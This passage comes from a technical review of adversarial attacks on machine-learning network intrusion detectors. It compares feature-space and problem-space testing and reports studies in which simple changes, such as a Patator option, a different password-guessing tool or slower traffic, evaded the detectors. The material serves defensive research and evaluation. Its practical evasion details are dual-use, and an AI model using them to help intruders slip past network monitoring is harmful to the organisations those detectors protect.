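An edited file also lacks the retransmissions and closed connections that the changes could trigger, unless the tester simulates them. TCP resends data that goes unacknowledged for too long, so extra traffic on a busy link can cause losses, which lead to more packets. A long delay can also make the server close the connection.

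Han and colleagues reduced these problems by choosing inserted packets that shouldn't provoke a response from the victim. They acknowledge that their attack works offline and that other machines' traffic could disturb some features. Edited captures are still useful for screening because they are easy to produce and the features in each extracted record will be consistent with one another, but an attacker has to send live traffic.

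### Validating altered traffic

A stronger test runs the attack in an isolated network that the tester owns:

1. Run the unaltered attack several times and keep the runs that the NIDS detects.
2. Alter the traffic as the attacking machine sends it.
3. Capture the traffic at the point where the NIDS would see it.
4. Extract the features with the same software and settings as the NIDS.
5. Confirm at the target that the attack still works.
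6. Classify the new records with the same trained model.

Without the first step, the tester could credit the alteration with evasions it didn't cause, because a model trained on CICIDS2017 may miss even unaltered password guessing on a different network. Repeating the unaltered attack also shows how much its features vary from run to run.

The capture point matters because a firewall or a busy link can change the traffic before it reaches the NIDS, which can change the number of records that extraction produces. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, studied detectors that compute features over fixed time windows. Their attack shifted packets between windows and sometimes left a window empty, so it produced no record. They report success both with and without these empty windows, because a missing record is different from one classified as benign.

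For the fifth step, the tester needs evidence from the target machine rather than from the capture. In a password-guessing test, the tester can put the correct password on the attacker's list and check whether the login succeeds. Han and colleagues couldn't do this because they didn't know the real password. For a flood, the tester can measure how many legitimate requests the server still answers.

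An evaluation should report results per attack run as well as per flow record. Suppose the NIDS detects 100 runs before alteration. After alteration, 70 of them raise no alert, and the login still succeeds in 55 of those 70, so the success rate per run is 55%. The rate per flow could be much higher, because a run still raises an alert if the NIDS misses nine of its ten flows and detects the tenth.

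## Changing the attacker's actions on the host

Editing a packet capture changes packets that already exist, whereas someone guessing SSH passwords first chooses a program and its settings, which then produce the packets. In *What is the Problem Space?*, Verkerken and colleagues argue that testers should also start by choosing the program and its settings.

### What the attacker can reach

An attacker can't change packets after they leave the machine, so Verkerken and colleagues conclude that the attacker's problem space consists of the actions available on the machines the attacker controls.

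An attacker could edit a recording of network traffic and send it again. This counts as an action on the host if the attacker has the necessary privileges, but the tester should then classify the traffic captured at the router, not the edited file.

They define a host-space perturbation in terms of an attacker who pursues a goal G through a set of operations O on a set of machines H. The perturbation is any different set of operations O′ that achieves G from the same machines. The attacker expects the NIDS to detect O and wants to avoid that, but gains no extra machines or privileges. O′ counts as a host-space perturbation even if the NIDS detects it.

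An attacker could validly change a port scan by running it more slowly or checking each port by hand, but not by using a command that needs administrator rights the attacker lacks.

The definition depends heavily on how the tester words the goal. "Find the open ports" allows almost any scanning program, but adding "slowly with this program" leaves few alternatives. The tester should settle the wording before running anything, because a broad goal gives more chances to find a variant that happens to evade detection.

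Verkerken and colleagues argue that these changes meet the conditions for problem-space attacks by definition, since the attacker actually performs them. But running the attack differently produces new records instead of transforming the existing ones. The number of records may also change, so the tester can't pair each new record with an original. The share of initially detected records that the classifier later misses is therefore undefined, and the tester has to compare detection rates between the two sets of traffic or between whole runs.

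### How rarely researchers had tested this

Verkerken and colleagues looked for earlier tests of this kind in 316 papers drawn from three reviews and the literature linked to three other works. They kept the 201 papers that used terms such as "adversarial attack" at least three times, and two researchers examined how each paper made its changes. They found none that clearly changed the commands on the attacker's machine. Only 12 of the 201 papers had collected original data from a real network.

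The borderline case is a 2024 paper in which Catillo, Pecchia, Repola and Villano used a Linux tool on the attacker's machine to delay its traffic. Using the tool this way requires administrator rights and also delays harmless traffic to the same target. Catillo and colleagues didn't specify what the attacker could do, so Verkerken and colleagues couldn't tell whether the change was valid.

The review is good evidence that such tests are rare in research on adversarial attacks. But it could easily have missed studies that ran several versions of an attack to see how well a detector generalises, because those studies may not use the word "adversarial". Verkerken and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked some papers.

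### One option in a password-guessing program

Their main experiment uses Patator, the tool used for the password guessing in CICIDS2017. Its connection-reuse option controls whether it keeps guessing over the same connection until the server closes it, by default after six failures, or opens a new connection for every guess. Changing the option takes a one-character edit to the command and no extra privileges.

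CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018 contain only the version with reused connections. Verkerken and colleagues trained five models on 80% of the benign flows and 80% of the password-guessing flows in repaired versions of each dataset, and kept the rest for testing. They also trained a set of models on all the attacks in CICIDS2017. To get traffic with separate connections, they ran Patator in a simulated network set up to resemble the original machines.

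They repeated the experiment without simulation on a home network with more than 35 active devices, including laptops, game consoles and smart bulbs. One laptop attacked another with each version of the attack, so they could train on either version and test on the other.

The models detected at least 99.3% of the password-guessing flows from the version they were trained on. The table shows the percentage of flows they detected from the other version, averaged over five repetitions.

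| Model | CICIDS2017, trained on guessing only | CICIDS2017, trained on all attacks | CICIDS2018 | Home, trained on reused connections | Home, trained on separate connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4 | 21.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 49.0 | 7.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 98.6 | under 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 0 | under 0.1 | 0 | 49.0 | 100 |
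| Deep neural network | 0 | under 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In 17 of the 25 combinations, the model detected almost nothing. The abstract's claim that detectors miss every attempt after the change is too strong, because three combinations were almost unaffected and five detected part of the traffic.

Such robustness can be fragile. The gradient-boosting model detected 98.6% of the new version when trained on password guessing alone, but almost none when trained on every attack in the dataset. Verkerken and colleagues attribute the drop to a trade-off between covering many attacks and detecting a specific one. The high detection rate may also have been luck, since nothing in the training data required the model to handle separate connections.

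In the dataset experiments, the simulated network could also have caused the missed detections. *ConCap* (Verkerken, D'hooge et al., 2025), which introduced the simulator, tested this by running the original attack in it. Models trained on the password-guessing traffic in the datasets detected between 85.9% and 100% of the simulated flows. The simulation can therefore explain a drop of several percentage points in the detection rate, but not a drop to 0.

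### Other tools, network conditions and operating systems

Verkerken and colleagues also tried two other password-guessing programs, Hydra and Medusa, against the models trained on Patator with reused connections. They then went back to Patator and changed the network or the operating system instead. The network tests covered 24 combinations of delay, packet loss, corruption and duplication. For the operating system, they replaced Ubuntu 16 with Ubuntu 18, which they call an almost invalid change because an attacker would need physical access to the machine. The detection rates, in percent for CICIDS2017 / CICIDS2018, were:

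| Model | Hydra | Medusa | Network conditions | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.9 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 74.3 / 72.9 | 75.0 / 75.0 |
| Random forest | 1.8 / 0 | 65.8 / 0 | 99.3 / 0 | 84.9 / 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 88.3 / 72.9 | 95.6 / 75.0 |
| Support vector machine | 89.0 / 89.5 | 21.4 / 33.4 | 74.9 / 73.3 | 75.0 / 75.0 |
| Deep neural network | 94.1 / 90.2 | 22.1 / 87.9 | 82.2 / 74.9 | 76.8 / 75.0 |

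An attacker with more control over the host doesn't necessarily have better ways to evade detection. Switching programs needs no special rights and often defeated the models. Changing the network conditions requires administrator rights but defeated only one model, the random forest trained on CICIDS2018. Changing the operating system also defeated only that model.

The effects of the network and operating system may be weaker than the table suggests. In *ConCap*, the gradient-boosting model trained on CICIDS2017 detected 86.9% of the simulated original attack, slightly less than it detected after either change in the table. For that model, the simulation itself could account for the whole drop.

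Some changes barely affect the traffic. Verkerken and colleagues report that running more guesses in parallel against a single server left the flows and the detection rates unchanged. The counts in *ConCap* do differ slightly. When connections are reused, there are 578 connections with one thread and 595 with five.

### Multiplying by six

A tester who knows what the option does might calculate the new records instead of running the experiment. A reused connection carries up to six guesses and a separate connection carries one, so the tester would expect a flow with reuse to have about six times as many packets.

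Verkerken and colleagues tried this with the home-network data. For the flows with separate connections, they multiplied the packet and byte counts by six and updated the dependent features so that each vector still obeyed the domain constraints. They also did the reverse, dividing the counts for reused connections by six. They then ran each set of simulated flows through the models trained on the real flows they were meant to represent.

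Those models had detected nearly all of the real flows, so they should have detected the simulated ones too. The support vector machine and the neural network did, but the decision tree, random forest and gradient-boosting model detected none. A tester relying on the simulated flows would have reported that the attack completely evades three models that detect the real one.

Packet counts from *ConCap* help explain the failure. Two physical machines worked through the same 3,400 guesses with each setting:

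| | Packets | Flows | Packets per flow | Guesses per flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate connections | 95,194 | 3,400 | 28 | 1 |
| Reused connections | 33,103 | 578 | 57 | 5.9 |

A connection reused for six guesses has only about twice as many packets as a connection with one guess, because the SSH handshake and key exchange happen once per connection. If each guess adds the same number of packets, these counts imply about 22 packets for opening and closing the connection and 6 for each guess. Multiplying the one-guess packet count by six gives too high a total, because it counts the 22 packets six times.

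Other features changed by quite different amounts. On the home network, a flow with reused connections had 60% more forward packets, 155% more backward packets and 53% more forward bytes, and it lasted about five times as long. (One sentence in the paper and the label on its chart give the opposite direction for duration, but the packet counts and the way the tool works show that the flow with reused connections is longer.) Packets per second fell by 60%, as expected when the packet count doubles and the duration grows fivefold. Multiplying the packets by six can't reproduce that fall, because the rate would rise sixfold if the duration stayed the same and wouldn't change if the duration also grew sixfold.

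Dividing by six produces a more obvious error. A reused connection with 57 packets becomes a flow of nine or ten packets, but a single guess over its own connection takes about 28, so the simulated flow is too short to contain one complete login attempt. Its total size can still equal its packet count times its mean packet size, and its rate can still equal its total size divided by its duration.

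This is why internal consistency doesn't make a record faithful to an attack. The rules describe how the extractor calculates one column from others. They hold for a flow of 10, 57 or 168 packets, but don't cover how SSH opens a connection or when a server closes one.

Six is a crude guess, which weakens the test. Using the measured ratios would have given a closer estimate. Verkerken and colleagues reply that this would be pointless, because measuring the ratios requires running the attack, and the tester could then use the real flows. I find that convincing, although one failed estimate doesn't show that every estimate would fail.

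The same mistake can make a defence fail. The doctoral thesis *Towards Secure and Generalizable Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Verkerken, 2025) also describes training models on the multiplied and divided flows and testing them on the real attack. The three tree-based models again detected nothing. When Verkerken instead retrained the home-network models on traffic from running the other version in the simulator, all five detected at least 98.8% of the real flows.

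### An attack on the model or a gap in its training

A critic could say these results show an ordinary failure to generalise. The models were trained on one version of password guessing and tested on another, and nobody used the models to choose how to change the attack. Researchers have long known that a NIDS can work well on one network and badly on another.

Much of the evidence fits this view. On the home network, the tree-based models failed in both directions, so neither version is inherently stealthier. When Verkerken and colleagues plotted the flows, the two versions formed separate clusters, and they attribute the missed detections to records unlike the training data. Models also miss attacks that nobody has disguised. In *ConCap*, Verkerken and colleagues tested models trained on all the attacks in CICIDS2017 or CICIDS2018 against three recently published software exploits. Average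 detection was below 60% for all three and usually below 25%.

An autoencoder's detection rate on CICIDS2017 fell from 99.8% to 0% when Patator switched to separate connections. If the autoencoder was trained only on benign traffic, as is usual in a NIDS, unfamiliar flows should have raised its reconstruction error and triggered alerts. The new flows may therefore have resembled benign traffic more closely than the original attack did.

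Verkerken and colleagues answer that "adversarial perturbation" now covers more than tiny changes to the features. Security researchers also use the term for edits to malware or phishing pages, which can change the features a great deal. Verkerken and colleagues count a changed command as an adversarial perturbation because the attacker expects detection and acts differently to avoid it.

I think both descriptions are correct, because the model has a gap in its training and an attacker can use it deliberately. But to choose the right variant without feedback, the attacker has to guess which version the defender trained on, and a wrong guess may raise an alert.

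Models can easily be retrained to detect a known variant. After Verkerken and colleagues added flows from a variant to the training data, every model detected more than 99.9% of that variant's remaining flows and did no worse on the original tests. But they warn that one round of retraining can't cover every variant, and that training on too many variants of one attack could weaken detection of other attacks.

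### How far the evidence reaches beyond SSH

Most of the detailed evidence concerns SSH password guessing. Verkerken and colleagues reply that they aimed to show that such changes can work, not that they always do, and they add smaller tests of other attacks. For models trained on CICIDS2017, the detection rates were:

| Attack | Original version | Changed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sending many guessed web addresses to a server | 95–100% | 0–20% |
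| Port scan | 99–100% | 57–71% |
| Slow denial of service | 99.9–100% | 0% |

The port-scan result is the least dramatic, probably because some of the variants closely resembled the scans in the dataset.

The 0% for denial of service is harder to interpret. One of the "changed" versions ran the tool with its default settings, and the models missed that too. Without a run of the dataset's exact attack in the same simulated network, it's unclear whether the 0% comes from the changed settings, the simulation or a different version of the tool.

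A test on a dataset of smart-device traffic has a similar problem. All five models missed a denial-of-service variant, and four of the five missed a password-guessing variant. But the dataset's documentation doesn't give the original commands, so Verkerken and colleagues could only infer that their own commands were different.

All these detectors also classify individual flows. Verkerken and colleagues expect that a detector based on which machines communicate might be unaffected by the Patator change, since the same two machines communicate either way. A detector that counts connections might even work better. In the *ConCap* measurements, switching to separate connections raised the number of connections to the SSH server from 578 to 3,400 and nearly tripled the number of packets.

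## What a test in feature space or problem space can prove

A classifier receives a feature vector even when the attacker only changes one Patator option. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) use this fact to justify testing in feature space. They argue that every attack on the traffic eventually changes the features, so a test that changes the features directly also measures robustness to attacks on the traffic.

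### When a feature-space test covers real attacks

Let A be the set of feature vectors that the attacker's possible actions would produce, and let R be the region that the test covers, such as every vector within a distance ε of the original. If the classifier flags every vector in R, and R contains A, then it flags all of those attacks. The tester doesn't need packets or knowledge of how the attacker would produce any particular vector. The conclusion holds even if R includes impossible vectors, because flagging those too only makes the test stricter than necessary.

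Such tests are also quick and easy to repeat, so researchers can try many more designs than they could by sending live traffic. Zaro's main experiment covered four detectors, several attacks and five repetitions, and took 76 minutes on one graphics card. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) ran about 2,200 experiments on small networks that each took between 7 and 37 seconds to train.

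elShehaby and Matrawy's 2025 study is an example of what this speed allows. They trained five networks with one to five hidden layers on CICIDS2018 and attacked them with FGSM. The budget ε is in standard deviations, and the table gives the percentage of malicious flows that each network detected.

| Hidden layers | No attack | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.8 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 97.8 | 53.3 |
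| 3 | 99.9 | 95.6 | 28.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 0 |

Extra layers did not help before the attack and generally made the network easier to fool. Depth mattered much less on images of handwritten digits.

However, the containment argument can support only the conclusion that a classifier is robust. If the classifier misses a vector in R, that vector may lie outside A, where no attacker can reach it. In this experiment, FGSM changed all 78 features, whether or not an attacker could control them. The table is therefore good evidence that the five-layer network is more sensitive to its inputs, but weak evidence that an attacker could hide all the malicious flows from it.

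### Real attacks outside the region

A "robust" verdict depends on R containing A, and a small perturbation budget gives no assurance of that. Suppose a tester lets each of four features of the SSH flow change by up to 20%. Here are three altered versions:

| Change | Packets | Total bytes | Mean size | Duration | Inside the region? | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original flow) | 12 | 1,800 | 150 | 3 s | Yes | Yes |
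| Pad ten packets by 24 bytes each | 12 | 2,040 | 170 | 3 s | Yes | Yes |
| Edit only the total | 12 | 2,100 | 150 | 3 s | Yes | No |
| Send the same packets more slowly | 12 | 1,800 | 150 | 45 s | No | Yes |

The region contains an impossible record and leaves out one that the attacker can produce by waiting. A classifier could therefore flag every vector within the 20% limit and still miss the slow attack, so the test would give false reassurance. Another classifier could miss only the record with the edited total, and the test would show a weakness that no attacker can use.

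Enlarging the region doesn't solve this. The limit would have to rise from 20% to 1,400% to include the slow attack. A limit that wide on every feature would also include ordinary SSH logins, so a classifier that flagged the whole region would flag legitimate users.

A better region has a different limit for each feature, based on what the attacker can do. In this example, the duration could range from 3 to 60 seconds, with the tester recalculating the rate and the gaps between packets. But the tester has to know how each action affects the features, and the surest way to find out is to run it. Some actions also produce flows that have no original record to measure from. For example, when Patator opens a new connection for every guess, the number of flows changes.

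### Evasions that the search misses

Even when the region is right, most attacks test only a tiny part of it. If 78 features can each move up or down by ε, the region has 2⁷⁸ corners, or about 3 × 10²³. FGSM tests one of them for each record and budget. If that vector doesn't evade the classifier, others in the region still may.

The choice of attack can determine whether a model appears robust. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* measured accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. On phishing data, XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting model, scored 0.980 under ZOO, almost the same as its accuracy without an attack. It scored 0.362 under Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error. A shortage of queries doesn't explain ZOO's failure, since it had about 980 per record at each budget and Square Attack had only 150. ZOO estimates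 a gradient by slightly changing each feature, but a tree model's output changes only when a value crosses one of the model's thresholds, so most of the estimates are zero.

Attack settings can have a similar effect. In the same experiments, PGD was less effective against a neural network than FGSM, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM could change it by the full 0.3.

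A tester can catch some of these failures by plotting the success rate against the budget. Every vector within a small budget also lies within a larger one, so the best possible attack can't do worse as the budget grows. When Espindola and colleagues let FGSM change both timing and volume features, its success rate fell once the budget ε exceeded 0.05, because the attack no longer found evading vectors that were still in the region.

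This problem also affects the main conclusion of *A No-Defense Defense*. elShehaby and Matrawy recommend a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and the activation function ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input. At ε = 0.5, attacks fooled this network less than 30% of the time, compared with more than half the time for deeper networks trained to resist attacks. They attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, in which its zero slope for negative inputs hides the directions that the attack needs. This doesn't remove the evading vectors. The only attacks tested were FGSM, PGD and BIM, which all follow gradients, so part of the measured robustness may disappear under a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack.

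An exact search avoids this uncertainty. For the tree-based models, Zaro expressed the search as a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation problem whose solver can prove that no solution exists. He could therefore state that, for at least 99.8% of the tested flows, no permitted change would hide the flow from the random forest. The method left 49 flows undecided across all runs, and its proofs cover only the region he defined.

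### What running the attack adds

A test in problem space needs no assumption about containment. If the attacker's machine sends altered traffic, the NIDS misses it and the login succeeds, that single run proves the attack is possible, at least against that detector on that network. Finding evading feature vectors does not prove this, even if there are thousands of them.

A problem-space test takes more time and equipment than a feature-space test. It requires an isolated network, a way to confirm that the attack still works, and transformations designed for the kind of object being altered. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) reports times for Windows malware. PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter a feature vector. AIMED, which alters the program file and runs it in a sandbox to check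 that it still functions, took 45.3 seconds. At those rates, 1,500 examples take 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED.

A failed attack in problem space also proves little, because the result holds only for the transformations tried. AIMED, for instance, has no operation that makes a program import another library, so it never changes the features that describe imports. A classifier that withstands AIMED could still be vulnerable to an attacker who adds an import. Similarly, a network detector that catches an attack despite padding may miss the same attack when it runs slowly.

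### Whether evasion is practical at all

In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical*, elShehaby and Matrawy argue that researchers assume far too much about what attackers can do. They draw an attack tree, a diagram of the conditions an attacker must meet to reach a goal. One branch covers editing the feature vector, which an outsider can't access. The other covers altering packets, where the attacker has to keep both the connection and the attack working, handle side effects on other features, and find packet changes that produce the wanted vector. That last step requires knowledge of the model and its features.

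They add that knowledge of a model goes out of date. In their experiment, three detectors retrained every day on a mixture of old and new traffic from CICIDS2018. The attacker calculated changes from the first day's model and used them that day, one day later or two days later. These are the percentages of malicious flows detected under PGD:

| Detector | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
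|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100 | 50.1 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| Support vector machine | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Convolutional network | 100 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

Retraining helped a lot, but the neural network still missed more than a tenth of the malicious flows. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 58.4% on the first day, but most of its errors were false alarms on benign traffic that the experiment had also altered. False alarms can burden a security team but don't hide an intruder, and the network still detected 92.0% of the attacks.

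The paper's title is broader than its argument. elShehaby and Matrawy state that they don't claim such attacks are harmless, and they identify three routes that could work:

- Blind changes need no knowledge of the detector. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi padded packets with 1 to 100 random bytes. The drawback is that padding can make traffic easier to detect.
- Side channels replace the detector's answers with indirect signs, such as response times and dropped packets. These signs also vary for unrelated reasons, and collecting them takes a long stay in the network.
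- A substitute model lets the attacker prepare changes elsewhere. In the example they discuss, by Debicha and colleagues, the attacker had half of the target's training data, which is hard to believe of an outsider.

Blind changes are the main reason not to read the title literally. Most of the conditions in the attack tree apply to an attacker who starts with a target vector and then looks for packets that produce it. An attacker who pads packets or switches password-guessing programs has no target vector, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to make little difference to such blind changes. Padding sometimes worked in their earlier tests, and the Patator experiments show that an ordinary program option can defeat many models.

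The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that an outsider would find it very hard to carry out a gradient-based attack on a private detector that changes often. elShehaby and Matrawy also cite an earlier review that found no known case of a real attacker calculating gradients. That fits their argument, but we would equally expect it if simpler methods usually work.

### Training on examples that could not exist

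Impossible records might still be useful in adversarial training, which adds altered records, with their correct labels, to the training data so that the model learns to classify them properly. If easily generated, unrealistic examples protected a model against realistic attacks, defenders could avoid most of the effort of problem-space work.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. They trained one version of each model on unrealistic examples and another on realistic ones, then ran a realistic attack against both. The table shows the percentage of altered inputs that each version classified correctly.

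| Data | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
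| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words, while TextFooler replaced them with synonyms. Training on misspellings gave only slight protection, and training for four times as long didn't close the gap. Training on TextFooler's examples also protected the models against PWWS, another attack that uses synonyms. On the tweets, accuracy under PWWS rose from 18.45% to 44.95% after training on TextFooler's examples, and to 28.01% after training on misspellings.

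The botnet result is the most encouraging, since none of the PGD examples used in training satisfied the domain constraints. It shows that training on impossible vectors can protect a model against valid ones. But the test attack, FENCE, also works in feature space, and nobody turned its valid vectors into traffic, so the experiment doesn't show protection against altered packets.

The perfect scores also need a check on false alarms, because a model that labeled every record as botnet traffic would score 100% too. Dyrmishi and colleagues report each model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks malicious records above benign ones; guessing gives 50%. The Rbot model trained on PGD examples had an AUC of 63.52%, the same as with ordinary training. Adversarial training did not make the detector worse by this measure, but the detector was already poor, and AUC doesn't give the number of false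 alarms at the threshold in use.

On malware, training examples didn't help just because they were valid. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the model on examples that all obeyed the stated constraints, generated with MoEvA2, a version of the evolutionary search MOEVA. The model then classified 75.75% of AIMED's files correctly, slightly fewer than with ordinary training. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no visible difference. MoEvA2 had changed only features that count bytes, whereas AIMED also changed many features that describe the functions a program imports. The PGD result is a less direct test, because the malware model was a random forest and PGD needed a separate neural network to find its changes.

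Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when they move records in the same direction as realistic ones, by a similar distance. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.39 for malware, where there was no protection, and 0.88 for the Neris botnet, where protection was complete. But it was also high for the film reviews, at 0.89, and protection there was slight. The Neris and film-review figures may not be comparable, because the first was calculated from the features and the second from the model's internal representation. Still, the film-review result shows that a similar direction doesn't guarantee protection.

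There is less evidence on network traffic altered before feature extraction. In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo and colleagues doubt that FGSM examples are a good way to harden a NIDS, especially when the attacker alters the traffic itself. But their experiment covered denial-of-service attacks, so it can't show whether the same is true of other attacks.

Studies that report a benefit from adversarial training often measure it with the same type of edit used in training. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, training on FGSM examples raised a neural network's average accuracy under attack by 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered its accuracy on unaltered data by 2% to 4%. That gain applies to edited feature vectors, so a defender who wants protection against altered packets should test on altered traffic kept out of training.

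### Two studies that limit their claims

Two papers from November 2026 report feature-space results without overstating them. Nassiri et al. studied tabular foundation models, which are trained on many tables and classify new rows by comparing them with labelled examples supplied at prediction time. Their attack could edit every feature, so they claim only a "model-space vulnerability".

They also compared the attack with random noise under the same limit. For one of the models, TabICL, on CICIDS2017, the attack changed 35.1 percentage points more predictions than noise did at ε = 0.05, but only 0.6 points more at ε = 0.5. At the larger limit, almost any disturbance changed the model's predictions, so the attack's high success rate was little evidence of its strength.

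This comparison probably favours the attack somewhat. The noise was spread evenly between −ε and ε, so its average size was half of ε, while PGD tends to push features towards the full ε. Zaro's control moved each of the 42 features the attacker could change by the full ε in a random direction. At ε = 0.5, a convolutional network detected 96.7% of the attack flows under that control but only 22.0% under PGD, which is stronger evidence that direction matters.

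Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones. To test this, he removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and measured how many of that family's flows each model detected. The thresholds allowed about 1% of benign flows to raise an alert.

| Model | Known attacks, worst alteration up to ε = 0.2 | Families missing from training |
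|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

Random forest and XGBoost were equally robust to alterations, but XGBoost detected only about half as many flows from unfamiliar families. These families are real attacks outside the region around the known ones, so the containment argument doesn't apply to them.

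Most of the altered flows were inconsistent, so Zaro repeated the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step. The worst-case figure rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the convolutional network and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for FT-Transformer. The inconsistent records had therefore hardly affected the result, unlike in Grini and colleagues' experiment, but Zaro had to run the consistent version to establish this.

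He rightly limits his conclusion to these benchmarks and this attacker, where a robustness score doesn't indicate how well a detector will find new attacks. He calls the scores the worst case over the attacks he ran, not a guaranteed minimum.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Espindola and colleagues would accept a claim that a whole NIDS is vulnerable only with evidence that the classifier gives the wrong answer and that altered traffic can produce a compatible record while still doing harm. Other claims need less evidence, or evidence of another kind:

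| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is sensitive to small changes | Altered vectors within a stated budget that change answers which were correct before, with a comparison against random changes of the same size | A success rate that includes records the classifier already got wrong |
| The record is valid | A pass on every stated rule, with the rules tested on genuine records from the same extractor | A small distance from the original record |
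| The attack is feasible | Traffic from an action open to the attacker, missed by the NIDS, with confirmation at the target that the attack worked | A valid vector that evades the classifier |
| The detector is robust to a stated set of attacks | A region that contains the vectors those attacks produce, and an exact search or proof that covers the whole region | Survival of one attack method, or of a few packet alterations |
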